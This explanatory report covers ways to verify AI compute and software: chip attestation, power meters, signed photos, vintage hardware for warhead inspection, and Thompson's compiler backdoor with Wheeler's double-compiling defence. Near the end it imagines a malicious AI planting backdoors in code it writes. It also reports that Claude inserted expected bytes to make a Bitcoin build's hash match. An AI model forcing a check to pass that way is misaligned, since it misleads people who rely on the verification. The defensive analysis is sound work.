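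Some of the necessary hardware already exists. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100 chip has a key built in at the factory, checks its software's signature and issues signed reports, but using these features to enforce AI rules still needs research and development. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such hardware to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Checking an unwilling government would be much harder, because everyone in that pilot wanted it to work.

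A signed report can prove that a chip did some permitted work, but not that its owner reported all of the chip's work. The owner could turn the reporting feature off for a weekend or delete a certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest startup software that the owner can't disable and that records every job, but nobody has yet shown that such software could withstand a determined owner.

Chips that the verifier doesn't know about are a separate problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It was looking only for large sites, so governments could find more. Satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but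 might miss smaller ones.

### Power meters, network taps and inspectors

A power meter can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's key. It sits outside the server, where the owner's software can't change its readings, and every calculation uses some electricity. But in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that power readings alone are a weak check. In measurements on Nvidia A100s, their worst-case bound allowed hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity depends on the kind of arithmetic. When the verifier could also rerun the declared work under observation and impose further restrictions, the bound fell to 5.9%.

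In a data center with 100,000 chips, 5.9% is equivalent to 5,900 chips. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale use, so power readings are better at ruling out a huge secret project than a large one.

Network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips, could show more about what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues think some versions could be added to existing data centers, including ones with insecure chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway for this purpose that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. The design is still only schematic, but it would avoid the hardest part of attestation between rivals.

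Inspectors and whistleblowers need the least new technology. Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and four include checks built into chips. But an inspector can't tell what a rack of servers is computing by looking at it, and a whistleblower program works only if somebody who knows about a violation is willing to report it.

Attestation could give more detail than the other methods, which all have to infer from outside what a chip is doing. For now, though, an owner can defeat it too easily when it is used alone. It becomes much more useful if inspectors seal the servers and open a random sample, because an owner then has to extract a key without leaving a trace. A government choosing only one method for next year should choose inspectors, and add attestation where the chips support it.

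### Cameras that sign their pictures

C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, applies a simpler version of the idea to pictures. The camera hashes the picture and some details about how it was taken, then signs the result. Editing software can add a signed list of its changes. Anyone with the file can check the signatures to see whether someone has altered it since the last one. Leica sold the first such camera in 2023.

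Nikon introduced its image authenticity service on August 27, 2025, in an update for its Z6III camera (Nikon, 2025). The photographer Adam Horshack soon showed that the camera could put a valid signature on a fake, and Nikon confirmed a problem on September 4. It suspended the service and then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Horshack got the valid signature without breaking the cryptography, because the camera signed pictures that it should have refused.

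Revoking the certificates didn't fully solve the problem. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other websites for checking pictures went on accepting the fakes. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) makes a similar point in its title, since Nikon can't make every website check for revoked certificates. Revocation also hurt honest photographers, because timestamps couldn't separate their pictures from the fakes. A timestamp can keep a picture valid if it was signed before a key leaked, but this flaw was present from the day of the update.

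Even a camera without such flaws can sign a photo of a screen showing an AI-made picture. Sony addresses this by recording the distance to different parts of the scene, which can show that the camera was pointed at a flat screen. A forger could perhaps build a three-dimensional scene to get past this check, but could not build thousands of them quickly.

Signing is most valuable for a photo or video that is the only record of an event, such as a phone video of a police shooting. Phones are therefore more important than professional cameras. Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, signs every photo taken with its camera app and can add a trusted timestamp even offline.

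### Who else gets control of the device?

Nvidia says it wants its chips to have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of the same name, replies that the bill explicitly forbids these things. But the sentence it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), so a manufacturer could still add either one.

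Foreign buyers have reason to worry about backdoors in their chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip, citing US lawmakers' calls for chips to include tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. Buyers can't easily check, because Nvidia also supplies the features that would let a chip prove what it runs.

A timed signal reveals little more than a rough location, but some proposals would make chips stop working unless a verifier regularly renews their permission. Whoever controlled that permission, including a thief who stole the verifier's key, could shut down a rival's hospitals as well as a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the verifier see requests for permission but not refuse them. The second option gives up enforcement but removes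 most of the danger, which seems a good trade for governments that don't trust each other.

Signed pictures can endanger the people who take them. According to Nikon's manual, the signed record can include the photographer's name as well as the date, time and camera. That helps a photographer who wants credit, but it could get someone who films soldiers arrested. Leaving out the name isn't enough if the camera signs every picture with the same certificate, because police could match an anonymous protest photo with a signed family snapshot. Google avoids this by using a new key for each Pixel photo. People who turn signing off for safety may find that others trust their pictures less.

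### Keys that nobody can replace

A photographer can download a new certificate, but a key or startup program built permanently into a chip usually lasts as long as the chip. In its December 2026 advisory, the NSA asked operators to prioritize the firmware signatures and built-in hardware that secure startup relies on, warning that these "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition" (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The article also quotes Keenan Skelly, a security executive who considers much of the recent alarm an overreaction and says nobody has broken RSA. But Skelly singles out this part of the advisory because organizations can't fix such equipment with a software update and haven't budgeted to replace it.

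The H100's built-in key uses a 384-bit elliptic curve. Intel's reports use a 256-bit curve, the kind that this year's undisclosed AI discoveries may have weakened. A forger who broke either curve could sign false reports without touching the chip.

Owners may be able to renew a chip's identity much as archivists renew a timestamp. While the old key is still safe, the chip creates a post-quantum key and signs it with the old one, and someone timestamps the result. But nobody can change the startup program after the chip leaves the factory. If that program accepts software signed the old way, a forger who breaks the old signature scheme could load software that misuses the new key.

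Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $600 billion. A separate security device next to each chip would be cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the device would take one to two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and add to existing chips. Inspectors would have to find those chips before the devices could be added.

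From January 1, 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant cryptography, Otto reports. The rule doesn't cover most AI data centers. Buyers who want to comply have few choices, since only 16 post-quantum products had the relevant federal certification in September, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026).

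Missing this deadline for AI chips would be a setback, but not a permanent one. If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year (an illustrative rate), the chips in use at the end of 2026 will supply only an eighth of it by the end of 2029, even if all of them are still running. Better keys in the 2028 chips would therefore cover most computing fairly soon. There would still be millions of older chips, though, and governments would have to watch them by other means until they wore out.

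A camera has to sign a picture at the moment of capture, because nobody can go back and have it done later. Signed pictures and chip reports become harder to check as manufacturers shut down the services that list their certificates and revocations. A newsroom can keep its pictures checkable by saving those lists with each picture now and timestamping everything together. A data center can do the same with its chips' reports and the list of approved software.

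## Computers and compilers that predate capable AI

A buyer of a modern AI chip has to trust that the manufacturer hid nothing among its billions of transistors. An old chip's age gives the buyer another reason to trust it, because someone designing a processor in the 1970s could hardly have planted a function to defeat a use that nobody thought of until forty years later.

### Inspecting nuclear warheads with an Apple IIe

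If a country agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads, an inspector has to confirm that each one is real. The inspector can do this by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal design secrets. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore worked on "information barriers," devices that measure the radiation and display only pass or fail. The owner has to be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector has to be sure that the owner hasn't rigged it. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), arms control researcher Alexander Glaser says that an owner who also builds the device and controls the site "can design a machine that always gives you a green light."

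*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) proposed building inspection systems from 1970s electronics. No earlier design had satisfied both sides of an inspection. Hardware from that decade is thousands to millions of times less powerful than today's, which leaves little room to hide anything. It is also implausible that a chip made then contains an undiscovered flaw that would defeat an inspection system nobody had yet specified.

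They built a prototype from an Apple IIe, a home computer made in the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors and runs at 1 megahertz, and the inspection program takes up about 4,000 bytes. A detector sends the computer a pulse for each gamma ray, with a height that depends on the ray's energy. The computer sorts 262,144 pulses into 12 energy ranges and compares the counts $M_i$ with the counts $T_i$ from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

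$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}.$$

Chance alone adds about 1 to the score for each range, so a genuine warhead should score around a dozen. Kütt and Glaser set the pass mark at 100 for their tests. A range that should contain 10,000 counts but contained 11,000 would add 100 by itself.

They made 150 measurements of a radioactive cobalt source, which stood in for the genuine warhead, and 150 of the same source with a little cesium added. The two groups' scores were clearly separate. At the radiation levels they expect in a real inspection, each measurement would take two to three minutes, so one machine could measure 1,000 warheads in about 50 hours.

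Nobody has tried the prototype on a warhead, but in 2017 Glaser and others used the same type of detector to obtain a 12-number template from a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium.

Using old hardware does not protect any new parts added to it. Kütt and Glaser had to make two new circuit cards, one to power the detector and one to turn its pulses into numbers. If the owner rigged the second card, the device would accept a dummy even if nobody had tampered with the processor. Both cards have public designs that an inspector can check, but trust in them depends on that check rather than on age.

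The inspector also needs evidence that the processor is old. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so an owner could pass off a new chip with a hidden function as one from 1982. As with battleship steel, somebody has to know where the chip came from. Kütt and Glaser suggest x-raying the chip and comparing the image with the known layout, which enthusiasts have worked out from photographs and rebuilt with individual transistors. If that works, the chip's age hardly matters, because a new chip with the same layout would be just as good.

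### How a compiler can hide a change from everyone who reads the source code

Both sides can check a 4,000-byte program instruction by instruction. Most programs are far too long for that, so people read the source code programmers write. A program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed why reading the source code is not enough. The C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use an old copy to build each new one. Information can pass from copy to copy this way without appearing in the source.

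Thompson gave a harmless example. To add the symbol \v for the vertical tab character, a programmer first writes the character's numerical code, 11, into the compiler's source. After compiling that version, she can replace the 11 with \v, because the new compiler already translates \v into 11. The number is then gone from the source, but every later compiler still contains it.

A malicious change can survive in the same way:

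1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that detects when it is translating the computer's login program and inserts a secret password.
2. The attacker adds more code that detects when the compiler is translating its own source, and inserts both malicious changes.
3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source.

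Anyone who now reads the full source of the compiler and the login program will find nothing wrong. But recompiling the compiler's clean source with the installed compiler produces another malicious compiler. A timestamp on the source wouldn't help, because the source is genuine.

### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a test for this attack from an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. Suppose a programmer suspects a compiler $A$, which its makers say they built by compiling its source $s$ with an earlier copy of itself. To test $A$, she needs a second compiler $T$ that doesn't contain the same malicious code.

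1. She compiles $s$ with $T$ and calls the result $B$.
2. She compiles $s$ again, this time with $B$, and calls the result $C$.
3. She compares $C$ with $A$, bit for bit.

$B$ will differ from $A$, because $T$ translates source code into different instructions. But if $A$ faithfully implements their shared source, $A$ and $B$ do the same job. They therefore translate $s$ into identical files, and $C$ matches $A$. If $A$ contains Thompson's malicious code, nothing should cause $T$ to put that code into $B$, so $C$ won't contain it and won't match $A$.

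$T$ can be slow and lack features, as long as it can compile $s$ correctly. An ordinary bug or a date stored in the file can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't prove there was an attack. Wheeler demonstrated the method on GCC, a C compiler widely used in industry, and on three small compilers, including one with malicious code.

It also helps if $T$ is much older than $A$, because a compiler written long before $A$ is unlikely to contain malicious code aimed at $A$. The maker of a newer compiler could have targeted many older ones. Wheeler warns that this works only if people can show that $T$ is old. He suggests comparing independently kept copies and checking them with several kinds of hash.

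### Building a whole system from a few hundred bytes

Someone also had to build $T$ with a compiler. To avoid an endless series of compilers, programmers can start from a "seed," a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte.

Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how Guix, a version of Linux, did this in 2023 with a seed of 357 bytes. The seed only turns pairs of typed digits into bytes. For example, it turns the characters 58 into one byte, which the processor treats as one instruction. Programmers use the seed to build a slightly more capable tool, then use that tool to build another, and eventually reach a minimal C compiler. From there, they build an old version of GCC, then a newer one, and finally more than 22,000 software packages.

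Anyone using the Guix build still had to trust the Linux kernel that ran it and the 25-megabyte program that managed it, which was about 73,000 times the size of the seed. Jansen (2025), in *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, went further with NixOS, another version of Linux. Jansen's build starts from a 512-byte seed that runs on a computer with no operating system, and uses a 256-byte seed for a later part. It builds its own kernel and produces a working NixOS installation in about 17 hours. The Rust compiler still came from ready-made files.

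The small-seed approach became part of NixOS's standard build environment on January 28, 2026, according to *Please review the draft for January's report* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2026). StageX, a version of Linux for secure infrastructure, starts from a seed of only 181 bytes.

There can be more to check than a tiny seed suggests. Faase (2025), in *Reviewing live-bootstrap*, points out that the project behind Jansen's first stage also depends on a lot of other source code. He spent two years studying the beginning of it. People also have to trust the processor and its built-in software, which no seed can replace.

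These builds need old source code. Since 2013, compiling GCC has required a compiler for C++, which is more complicated than C, so Guix has to build older versions first. Jansen found that some source files had disappeared from their web addresses and others no longer matched their hashes. A build that downloaded its files from the original sites needed manual help to finish.

### What changes when AI writes the code

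Wheeler imagined a government assigning hundreds of experts to Thompson's attack for decades. A malicious AI that wrote much of the world's code might not need the experts or a break-in, because programmers would install its changes themselves. If it had also written the second compiler, Wheeler's test could miss the attack, because both compilers might contain the same malicious code.

This attack is hypothetical, but people do use AI to build software without reading everything it writes. *Matching Hashes* (0xB10C, 2026) describes using Claude to rebuild the official Bitcoin program with a different set of tools and get an identical file, after earlier human attempts had stalled. Claude got a matching file by making about 80 changes to the build, which 0xB10C did not review. However, Claude couldn't reproduce a few of the bytes, so it inserted the expected values.

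The match proves nothing about those bytes, but it is good evidence about the rest of the program. Someone who saw only the matching hashes could not tell this case from one in which a script had copied the whole official file. People have to read how the file was built before they can rely on such a match.

People checking software can also compare it with a dated copy of the source code. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, took a snapshot of its active public projects on February 2, 2020, before AI could write much useful code. According to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*, the 21-terabyte snapshot fills 186 reels of film, stored 250 meters deep in a mountain on Svalbard. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* (2022) reports that the vault now also holds a guide, readable without a machine, to software and computers.

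In 2024 a programmer discovered that a maintainer of xz, a compression tool in many versions of Linux, had planted a backdoor in it. A copy from February 2020 predates that maintainer's first contribution, so an investigator could ignore any code that was already in that copy. An investigator in 2030 could do the same with a program that AI has edited for years, using a copy from before those edits.

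The Arctic snapshot has only the latest version of each project, without the history of who changed what. It also leaves out compiled files over 100 kilobytes from all but the more popular projects, so it is more useful for finding compilers' source code than for finding working compilers. A seed of a few hundred bytes would fit under the limit.

### Old code is free of new sabotage but not of errors

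Code from 2020 can't contain a backdoor planted in 2028, but it does contain many accidental flaws. One in Bash, a program that runs typed commands, went unnoticed from 1989 to 2014. AI now finds old flaws quickly, so a web server that ran only software from 2020 would be easy to break into.

Compiler bugs do less harm when the compiler is used only for comparison. A bug in the old compiler in Wheeler's test usually either doesn't affect the result or causes a mismatch that people can investigate. In his own tests, Wheeler ran into a problem with how a compiler handled 8-bit numbers. An old compiler can therefore be a good reference on a computer with no network connection, even if it isn't safe for building online software such as a bank's website.

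AI's skill at finding flaws also weakens the argument from age. Although a compiler from 2005 could not have been designed to sabotage source code from 2030, somebody in 2030 can design source code to exploit that compiler. Wheeler thought that such an attack would require knowledge of malicious code already in the old compiler. But an ordinary bug might be enough, if an AI found one that made the compiler mistranslate a harmless-looking line in exactly the way the attacker needed. Repeating the test with several unrelated old compilers would make this much harder, because the same source code would have to exploit all of them.

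### How much can old machines do?

A 6502 is fast enough for some cryptographic checks. At a rough guess, it needs 100,000 clock cycles to process 64 bytes with SHA-256. At that rate, it could check a 40-hash timestamp proof, like those in the proposal for the Internet Archive, in about 8 seconds and hash a one-megabyte file in 26 minutes.

| Check | Old machine that could do it |
|---|---|
| Compare a warhead's radiation with a template | Apple IIe, in two to three minutes |
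| Check a timestamp proof for a short document | Apple IIe, probably in under a minute |
| Build a compiler and operating system from a seed | Laptop from 2013 |
| Check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None that is practical, because the check needs far too much memory |

Jansen ran the whole build on a Lenovo ThinkPad T440p, a laptop model from 2013, although the last step needed an internet connection. Old computers have an advantage because the build can't start on machines that support only the newer boot standard. In June 2026, a developer wrote in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) that only the 32-bit version for Intel-type processors could start without an existing Linux kernel.

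Spare parts are a bigger problem than speed for the Apple IIe. The processor is easy to replace, since its current manufacturer estimates that total production may have reached ten billion. But power supplies and floppy disks wear out, and anyone using new memory chips would again have to ask what they contain. Kütt and Glaser are considering a simpler computer built around the 6502, with its program on punched cards that both parties can read.

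A 2013 laptop is cheap and easy to find today, but by 2035 it may be much harder to show that nobody has altered its chips or built-in software. A university that wants one as a reference could buy several now, store them with spare parts and copies of old compilers, and record who has access to them.
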